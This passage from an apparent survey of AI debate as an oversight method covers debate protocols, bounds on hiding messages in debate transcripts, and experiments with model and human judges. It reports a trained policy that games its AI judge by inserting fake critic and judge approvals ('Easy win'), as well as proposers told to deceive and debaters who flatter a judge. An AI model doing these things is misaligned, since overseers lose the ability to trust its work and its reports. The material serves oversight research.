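4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, which implies a verdict on the original claim. Alice gains if this verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
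5. Alice chooses one subclaim to debate next, and the process repeats from step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
6. After *d* rounds, a person judges the last subclaim, and Alice gains or loses according to how Bob's probability compares with that judgment.

Alice also earns a small opening reward if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. Bob's reward is always the negative of hers.

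Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the claim a probability of zero and says that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. His probabilities are consistent because the claim is false in every combination he allows. They give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Under the original rules, Bob would have had to find the false subclaim.

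A dishonest Bob could exploit this to deny a true claim by being slightly wrong about many subclaims. The protocol protects an honest Alice from this only if her argument is *stable*. A step in an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. If ρ is 4 and Bob is off by 0.8 on the conclusion, he must be off by at least 0.2 on some subclaim to stay consistent. Alice can pursue that subclaim, and the stakes rise by a factor of ρ in each round, so Bob gains nothing by spreading out the lie.

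The correction changed this definition. The first version, from June 2025, defined stability through conditional probabilities, with Bob estimating each subclaim in light of the earlier ones, and this led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the current authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error and fixed it by limiting the change in each subclaim's overall (marginal) probability. Some passages of the corrected paper, including its estimate of how many debates training would need, still use an older form of stability with two parameters, so they are less reliable than the theorem.

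The theorem has two parts. If Alice can solve every subclaim and her argument is stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. And for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. But the bound on Bob's computation grows with 2^(3q), a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims. The rewards are small, too. With ρ at 4 and three rounds, an honest Alice is sure of only 1/256.

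Barnes did not think the protocol solved her original examples. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) account of the first version, she wrote that the problem had always been to tell honest arguments of a certain kind from obfuscated ones, since a judge can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The correction does not solve this problem, because the protocol rejects Alice's claim, even if she is right, when she can find only unstable arguments.

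### Checking at random and banning fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. In its protocol, Bob looks at how Alice's argument fits together and either objects that it is too fragile or picks a subclaim at random. He doesn't need to estimate anything about the subclaims.

In their main example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, the real share is at most half, so she is wrong about at least one sixth of all the papers. Those are among the two thirds that she listed as supporting the claim. A paper drawn at random from her list is therefore a false one with probability at least

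(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Bob doesn't need any idea of which papers those are. Ten draws would find at least one of them 94% of the time.

If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single miscounted paper would overturn the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50. The table shows this for several versions of her claim about the 99 papers. The last column gives the typical number of random debates needed to catch a lie if the argument has three levels with the same structure.

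| Papers said to support the claim | Fewest that must be false if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a false one | Debates needed at three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 8 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 59 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 162 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 125,000 |

*Fractional block sensitivity* extends this calculation to rules other than majority voting. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that every set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of the weights on all the subclaims, and it is the ρ in the corrected definition of stability. For the 66 papers, a weight of 1/17 on each is enough, because overturning the majority means reversing at least 17 of them. The sum is then 66/17, or about 3.9.

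The weights also tell Bob how to choose. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, then the subclaims she got wrong form a set whose reversal overturns it, and that set has a weight of at least 1. Bob picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight, so he lands on a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ. The full protocol repeats this at each level:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into subclaims and says which are true. Under a rule that both sides accepted in advance, her answers must imply the claim.
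2. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it is above the agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob draws a subclaim at random, and it becomes the new claim.
4. At the bottom level, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

If Alice's original answer is wrong, she loses a debate of depth *d* with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever strategy she uses. She always wins if her answer is right, she can solve the subclaims, and she has an argument below the limit. With a limit of ρ = 4 and a depth of *d* = 3, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a wrong answer, so 293 debates catch it at least 99% of the time. Reading the whole argument would mean judging 99³, or 970,299, claims.

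How much work random checking saves depends on the type of argument. A proof with *q* necessary steps has a sensitivity of *q*, since one false step invalidates it, and random checking is no better than reading everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such arguments to formal proof checkers and using debate for claims that rest on many separate pieces of evidence. The weights can also be hard to calculate. They are easy to find for a majority vote, where all the supporting papers are interchangeable, but an irregular rule with 99 subclaims can require considering an enormous number of sets.

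Li and colleagues improve on the guarantee of prover-estimator debate, which limits Alice's reward only on average over many questions. Their protocol gives Bob the same chance of catching a lie on every question. It also lets each side follow one honest strategy against any opponent, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob has to adapt his strategy to Alice's to win.

They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better under the same assumptions. If every level has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε on both true and false claims needs at least

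(1 − 2ε)ρ^d

judgments. At ρ = 4, three levels and 90% accuracy, that is 52. The random protocol would reach the same accuracy with 147. The limit holds even if the checker can see the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help. It counts Bob's own predictions of human judgments as well as the judgments people actually make, which is why doubly-efficient debate doesn't contradict it. That protocol needs few judgments from people because Bob works through the entire argument himself.

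Both the guarantee and the limit treat human judgment as a black box that debaters can query but not look inside. For the guarantee, this means that whatever people say about the final claim counts as true, so a bias that most people share carries over into the result. For the limit, it means that nobody can exploit patterns in how people judge. Other protocols can make more use of these patterns. For example, Chen and colleagues' protocol needs no second debater if the judgments follow a simple enough algebraic formula. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the classical methods for looking inside the black box would work for people, because those methods would require something like the source code of human judgment.

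### What the theorems leave to training

These theorems describe how well the right players would do, but training has to produce those players. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else an overseer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This one concerns an AI research agent that might sabotage work inside an AI company, and it rests on four claims:

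- Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
- An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest while the company uses it.
- The company uses it in a setting that can tolerate some errors.

The theorems mainly support the second claim. They also help show why the fourth is necessary, because prover-estimator debate allows a small share of wrong answers even when training succeeds, and the theorem doesn't specify which questions will get them.

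Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could tell whether training had worked from Alice's average reward, which should be lower if she is dishonest. This test requires a Bob who plays nearly as well as the theorem allows, because a dishonest Alice could earn just as much as an honest one against a weak Bob. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but developers can't use it to build one, because each step of the construction requires the true answers. As a practical measure, the researchers recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

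Bob also needs to know what Alice knows. In a reply to a comment on his and Brown-Cohen's account, Irving wrote that Alice and Bob should be similar models and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or context. If Alice is much stronger, she may find arguments that Bob can't answer.

The theorems take the judge as given, but real debaters have to learn from its verdicts what it will accept. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied debaters who see a verdict after each debate but never the true answer. They constructed cases in which cooperating debaters learn to answer correctly after a fixed number of mistakes but competing debaters never can, so competition can prevent debaters from learning answers even when it is the right way to check them.

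Lechner and colleagues also found that debate can magnify a judge's errors. In ordinary learning from labels, the learner's error rate can eventually fall to about the share of labels that are wrong. For debate, they constructed problems where the best learner makes *d* mistakes under a perfect judge (*d* measures the problem's difficulty, not the depth of a debate). If the judge gets *k* debates wrong, every learner's number of mistakes grows in proportion to *d* × *k*. If *d* is 10, a judge who is wrong 1% of the time could leave the learner wrong about 10% of the time, up to a constant factor. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how close ordinary questions come to them.

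### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even if training goes well and the verdict is right, debaters choose how to argue. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is, using evidence she selected to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The debate isn't about the cause, so no one gets to challenge her on it.

To measure how much information can get through, the researchers used the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states a probability at each step. The judge has to tolerate small errors because honest estimates also vary, so Alice can send one message by raising every figure slightly and another by lowering them all. If the shift, Δ, is below 1/(16*d*), where *d* is again at least 150*K*, her chance of winning stays within about two percentage points of the honest value. Over a debate of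 *T* steps, the information reaching the judge grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, up to a fixed share of the message. With *K* at 1, Δ has to stay below 1/2,400, so sending much of even a yes-or-no message could take millions of steps.

Such a shift is too small for Bob to dispute at any single step, so Holland and colleagues also let him challenge the average error over the last *W* steps. This exposes a steady shift of 1/(d√W) or more. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time when she is right, while an Alice who shifts her figures by that much wins less than 1% of the time. Catching a shift of 1/(16d) requires the judge to audit all 256 steps in a window. A shift half that size requires auditing 1,024.

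The check detects only errors that lean in one direction. If Alice raised and lowered her figures in a pattern the reader knew, the errors would average out and the reader would still receive the message. Holland and colleagues therefore present the check as a limit on the one strategy they studied, not as a way to keep transcripts free of hidden messages. Their measure also counts all the information a transcript contains, whether or not the judge notices it or is swayed by it.

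## Does debate help a weaker judge reach correct verdicts?

The theorems about debate require the judge to answer only one small question, and they assume the judge answers it correctly. In most experiments, the judge reads the whole debate and picks the answer that seems right, so a misleading passage anywhere can decide the verdict. The first question is whether people or existing models can help a judge by debating, before anyone trains the debaters to win.

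### Debates about a story the judge has not read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested human debates about science-fiction stories several thousand words long. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers to a question about it, one of them right. The judge had not read the story and saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The study compared this with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer unopposed. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. With GPT-4 as debater and consultant, the difference disappeared.

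Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate between models helped weaker judges answer the same kind of question more accurately. They put more work into the prompts and used the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
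| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, then tested debate on nine tasks. In six of them, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Compared with letting the judge answer the question alone, debate clearly helped only on the tasks with a hidden text, and its benefit on the others was small or absent. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate made it less accurate on the text-only tasks.

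### Why those results flattered debate

A judge who hasn't read the story can hardly answer the question alone, so any relevant quotation helps. Much of the gain may therefore come from the debaters passing on information rather than from the judge getting better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Khan and colleagues' model judge was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story. The quotation checker was also important. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

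The consultants were also at a disadvantage, because Michael and colleagues assigned them the wrong answer half the time. They did this to imitate the worst case of training on human approval, where the model has learned to sound right whether or not it is. But a judge who trusts every consultant equally can't score above 50% under this rule. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk about these experiments, notes that Khan and colleagues' model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

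Suppose a judge believes a consultant 90% of the time, whether the consultant is right or wrong. If the consultant is assigned the correct answer half the time, the judge is right 50% of the time. If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 80% of the time, the same judge is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, without being any better at spotting errors.

That 74% would still be poor oversight, since the judge accepts 90% of the wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues made the fairer comparison by including only cases where the consultant, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer it would have given anyway. Judges believed consultants about equally often whether they were right or wrong. In debates, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice, which is what matters for gaming, but they also rejected more right ones. On the tasks with no hidden text, these two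 effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was about the same as with consultants.

### A test with nothing hidden

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed both features that had favoured debate. A model called the proposer solved a task. A weaker model, the judge, saw the task and the whole solution and labelled the solution correct or incorrect. In consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution. In debate, a second copy of the proposer's model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solution, so neither side had to defend an answer it had not chosen. The tasks were 976 programming problems, where hidden tests decide whether a program is right, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to work out a rule from example grids and fill in a new grid exactly.

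The researchers scored judges by *macro-F1*, so that a judge couldn't score well by accepting every solution. Macro-F1 is the average of two F₁ scores, one for each label, which combine precision and recall as in the access-control experiment. For "correct", precision is the share of accepted solutions that are right, and recall is the share of right solutions that the judge accepts. For "incorrect", precision is the share of rejected solutions that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 70%, but its F₁ scores are 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that accepts 65 of the right solutions and 10 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 85% and a macro-F1 of 0.81.

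The table's last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, first under consultancy and then under debate.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points of macro-F1) | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
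| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero, though the study could have missed a gain of less than about three to five points. Adding more argument on one side doesn't seem to have the same effect as adding a critic. On the two Qwen pairs, a second consultant who solved the problem independently made no clear difference for the larger judge and made the smaller one worse.

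Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. The share of all verdicts that accepted a wrong solution fell from 16.0% to 8.7% for the larger Qwen pair, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini, and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Claude. Dividing these figures by the debater models' failure rates on the tasks gives the approximate share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, which fell from 61% to 33% for Qwen, from 49% to 22% for Gemini, and from 70% to 47% for Claude. So even where debate helped, judges still accepted between a fifth and a half of the wrong solutions, and nobody had trained the proposers to fool the judge.

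### What separated the successes from the failures

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They measured this by comparing the critic's decisions (agree or disagree) with the verdicts of a judge that saw only the solution. Second, the judge must test the criticism rather than summarise it.

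In the three pairs that gained from debate, the critic was a better classifier than the judge, and a judge that read its criticism came within three points of the critic's macro-F1. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. All five debater models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this advantage, a common argument for debate, did not predict where debate would work.

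The judges in the two unsuccessful pairs also checked less when a critic was present. These figures are based on Claude Opus's labels of the judges' behaviour in the transcripts, which no person checked. Small differences between the percentages therefore mean little, but a fall from 82% to 31% is harder to dismiss.

Both conditions held for the same three pairs and failed for the same two, so the comparison can't show how much each matters. A further experiment gives better evidence for the first condition. The researchers kept the debates of the larger Qwen pair but replaced the judge with a copy of the critic's model. They also tried a simpler prompt without the instructions to distrust the proposer and work through an independent test. The table gives the macro-F1 for each combination.

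| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 |

The scores with debate barely changed, while the scores without it rose to about the same level. A critic adds little when the judge is already as good. The original prompt also accounts for about half of the 14-point gain, because its sceptical instructions hurt the smaller judge when it had no critique to read. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate for this pair. They did not repeat the logic puzzles with the simpler prompt, so the gains on those puzzles may be inflated too.

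### One objection tested, another explained away

In one of the programming problems, "Construct a tree", a program has to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a target, *s*. A node's subtree consists of that node and everything below it. The total is smallest when every other node is attached directly to the root. The root's subtree then has *n* nodes and each of the others has one, so the total is n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1. The proposer's program ruled out only targets below *n*, so it tried to build trees for targets from *n* to 2n − 2, which no tree can reach.

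Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and a trivial case with two nodes, wrote out a list of ticks, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed to the star. The judge derived the bound again and tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The smallest total for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program should have reported that no such tree exists, and the judge rejected the program. Testing the objection took one line of arithmetic and one tiny example, much less work than solving the problem.

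The failure occurred with the gpt-oss pair. The proposer's program started with *m* = 1, doubled *m* until it was at least *n*, and printed 4*m*. For *n* = 0 the right output was 1, but the program would print 4. The critic's objection cited this case but wrongly gave the program's output as 0. Tracing the program's three lines by hand would still have shown that the output was wrong. Instead, the judge produced a table of checks in which the program treated *n* = 0 as a special case and printed 1. The program had no such special case, but the judge accepted it with 99% confidence.

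A written check is therefore weak evidence that a judge has tested anything. Judges can also invent faults. In another debate, the judge of the larger Qwen pair rejected a correct program that both debaters had approved, citing a bug that a line of the program prevented.

### One criticism was enough

Rebuttals did not measurably improve the judge's verdicts. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, its macro-F1 on the three successful pairs was not significantly different from its score with a full debate, and 94–99% of its verdicts were the same. The shorter version cost about half as much for the Claude pair, at $0.76 a puzzle instead of $1.55. Kenton and colleagues similarly found no significant effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges did no better when they could question the debaters.

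In the theory, extra rounds are essential because they narrow a large dispute to a small one. These tasks may not have needed extra rounds because a dispute over whether a program fails on a given input is already small. The result doesn't show whether rebuttals would help if debaters trained against each other.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, suggest auditing debate before relying on it for a new kind of task. Developers would use a small set of tasks with known answers to measure whether the critic classifies solutions better than the judge. They would then run short debates and read the transcripts to see whether the judge tests what the critic says. This audit, like Arunkumar and colleagues' audit of faulty checkers, needs examples of known quality. For research proposals or long plans, developers would have to audit debate on easier tasks and hope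 that the result carries over.

The known answers should also be checked. In an earlier experiment by the same team on BigCodeBench, a widely used set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of solutions marked wrong after a debate and 30% when they saw only the solution. The team traced this to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, and an automated review flagged 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates including both ends of the range, but its test expected one date fewer. Debaters who followed the instructions convinced the judge but failed the test. The team also left out mathematics problems graded only on the final answer, because models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps.

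### Do people and models judge debates alike?

Most debate research uses models as judges because people are slow and expensive. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether models are good stand-ins for people. They recruited 507 people online and used ten scientific or technological subjects that few of them would know well. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each making three statements of up to 100 words.

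Someone who already knows the answer will probably be right after any debate, so the researchers measured participants' beliefs first. For example, a participant who believed that supersonic aircraft had never existed would probably choose the false statement that American policy in the 1970s supported exploratory research. The policy actually restricted an existing market. About half the participants in each condition started with the correct general belief and half with the false one. Each person chose between two specific statements, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and then chose again.

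Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement within the debate group was statistically significant, but debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain because the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. The percentages also imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so chance could easily produce a nine-point difference between their final scores.

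Combining several people's judgments helped somewhat more. When small groups voted after reading the debate, with votes weighted by confidence, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the members did not improve it further. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone in the two conditions that the researchers pooled for this analysis.

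The next table gives the results for models that judged the debates without any assigned belief.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that most of these models had already learned the facts in training, so a debate gave them little new information and could still mislead them.

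To make the models start out as mistaken as the people, the researchers also instructed them to hold a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. Averaged over both beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o made significant gains of about ten and seven points, so the paper's title is too sweeping. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough. A model that keeps its answer may therefore just be playing its assigned role well, unlike a person who actually holds a false belief.

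Model judges can therefore be misleading substitutes for human judges. A model that already knows the answer won't show the benefit that an uninformed person would get from debate. If it pretends not to know, it may still resist evidence that would persuade someone who really doesn't. Good results with people are an equally doubtful guide to whether a model will benefit from debate, and the judge in a training run will usually be a model.

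Panels of models didn't reliably solve the problem. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a copy that alone had a wrong answer. Forcing the copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, but the researchers had also given those judges different personal backgrounds, so the mix of models may not explain the improvement.

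### Is lying harder than telling the truth?

Debate relies on the assumption that lying persuasively is harder than arguing honestly. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, debaters were generally more persuasive when assigned the right answer. But a model that defends a wrong answer may believe it, and the assumption doesn't cover honest mistakes.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, measured the debaters' beliefs. They asked four models 300 questions of opinion, including moral dilemmas, five times each and then again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave the same answer after rewording. The models then debated each other on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge.

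All four models won more often when they argued for their own opinion. Yet another model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments without being told who wrote them or what the writer believed, and rated those against the writer's own opinion as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also cited more evidence. Something other than better arguments therefore apparently helped the sincere side win.

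Debaters may have won more often when arguing sincerely because the judge, Haiku, shared most of their opinions, even if sincerity gave them no advantage. Haiku picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating and whichever side each had taken. The study is therefore weak evidence that lying is harder. It also can't show whether the judge was right, because the questions have no agreed answers.

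The debaters also adapted to the judge. In a separate test, the researchers let each model choose which side to defend and described a judge who would disagree with the model's own opinion. The models often switched to the side the judge would favour. Without the description, they rarely argued against their own opinion.

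## Does debate still work once models are trained to win it?

Those experiments used debaters that had not been trained to win. Elasky and colleagues found that an untrained critic helps when it classifies solutions better than the judge does, but they did not study how useful debate is in training. Training might teach a critic to find more real faults, but it might also teach both debaters to exploit the judge, and a training run requires far more verdicts than anyone can audit.

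### Debaters with assigned answers

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first positive result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They returned to the questions about stories that the judge can't read, and trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to argue for an assigned answer. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts, because the original model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

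At each turn, a program sampled two speeches from the same debater, played the debate to the end after each one, and scored both speeches by the judge's final confidence. Direct preference optimisation then trained the debater to favour the higher-scoring speech. After two rounds of training, each adding 7,512 pairs of speeches, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself had risen from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by four percentage points. Training a consultant in the same way also made it more convincing, but did not make the judge more accurate.

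Arnesen and colleagues also tried two fairer kinds of consultancy. The table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over all stages of training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Only the debaters could reply to each other, so replies seem to account for at most two of the nine points between the first row and the last. Debates with no replies led to equally accurate verdicts. The trained debaters mainly learned to supply more evidence, quoting almost twice as many words from the story as before. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from passing on information, as in the earlier experiments with hidden stories. The debaters also had to defend whichever answer they received, so training couldn't teach them to choose the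 right one.

### One model as proposer and critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind let the model choose its own answers. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model's verdicts supply the reward. The team used competition mathematics problems with known answers, and used those answers only to measure the results, not in the debate training.

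The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The judge got about two thirds of the problems right when it solved them itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The same policy played both proposer and critic. As proposer, it reasoned privately and wrote a solution. As critic, it read the solution, reasoned privately and wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The proposer's reward was *r*, the share of votes in its favor. The critic's reward was 1 − *r*, minus a penalty for words over the limit.

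For comparison, the researchers trained the proposer with no critic, so the judge read only the solution. They also trained it with RLVR on the known answers, which gives a rough upper bound on what a judge-based method could achieve.

To detect gaming, they tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. Their measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

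where TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and right ones that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.63. If the policy then learns to write so persuasively that the judge accepts 68 right and 25 wrong solutions, the share of accepted solutions rises from 75% to 93%, but the MCC falls to 0.25.

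### What the critic changed

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell steadily, and accuracy on new problems peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak about 40% of the way through training.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
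|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known answers (RLVR) | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the ceiling. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher than that of the judge alone, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent. The gain is also only two points. The results after the peak matter more for oversight, since a developer without the answers can't tell when to stop training.

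Part of the delay in gaming may come from slower training rather than from the critic. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower training would delay gaming even without a critic, so comparing the runs step by step probably overstates the critic's benefit. It doesn't explain the higher peak as easily, though a lower learning rate can sometimes raise a peak too. A run with the judge alone at the same reduced learning rate would help separate the critic's effect from that of slower training.

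The transcripts are better evidence that the critic changed what the policy learned. Without a critic, the policy learned to impersonate the judge or a critic inside its solutions. About 90% of its solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The policy answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 would arrive straight after lunch and be typed first. The correct count is 704, because letter 9 might also arrive later in the afternoon or have been typed before lunch. Below its solution, the policy added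 two invented passages, one in which the critic approved all five steps and one in which the judge found the logic clean. It ended one of them with "Easy win." The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

This behaviour did not take hold in the debate runs. In one example, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. It found a lower bound of about 3.62 for one quantity and calculated its answer as if the quantity could equal that bound. The critic objected that no three positive numbers produce that value. The judge tested the objection by working out that a certain equation would need three equal solutions, which is possible only if the quantity is 3. It then tried at length to solve the whole problem and failed, but it still rejected the wrong answer. The judge could check the objection without being able to find the answer,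 which is the kind of help debate is supposed to provide in theory.

### A weaker judge and an extra rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues next weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. Such a judge can hardly solve the problems, so it has to rely more on the debaters. They compared showing the judge the solution alone, the solution with a critique, and the solution with a critique and the proposer's rebuttal.

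Each added turn made the judge's verdicts more robust and the policy more accurate. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a policy almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and only a critique. The two judges also deteriorated at about the same rate, although the weakened one started lower. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level, because a poor but steady judge still moves training in the right direction. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal had made no difference.

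The proposer learned to write rebuttals with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge focused more on mathematical detail when it read a rebuttal. The researchers call this only a tentative point in favour of longer debates.

### Policies told to mislead

In another test, the proposer had instructions to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. It complied at first, sometimes clumsily. One solution contained the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." As training continued, the proposer ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and its peak accuracy was close to that of a proposer with ordinary instructions. This also happened with the weakened judge, even when the critic had instructions to deceive too, although the judge's verdicts were then less accurate.

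Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than hiding an error. But the same recovery occurred without a critic, so debate doesn't fully explain it. Debate did protect against later gaming of the judge, which the policy without a critic went on to do. An instruction is also much easier to overcome than a goal that a model has already acquired in training, and Kenton and colleagues leave testing such a goal for later work.

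### Numbered steps were not enough

The team also tried to make solutions easier to check without adding a critic. It required the proposer to write numbered steps, each under a character limit, so that the judge could examine one small piece at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with unrestricted solutions, and the policy eventually gamed the judge more severely.

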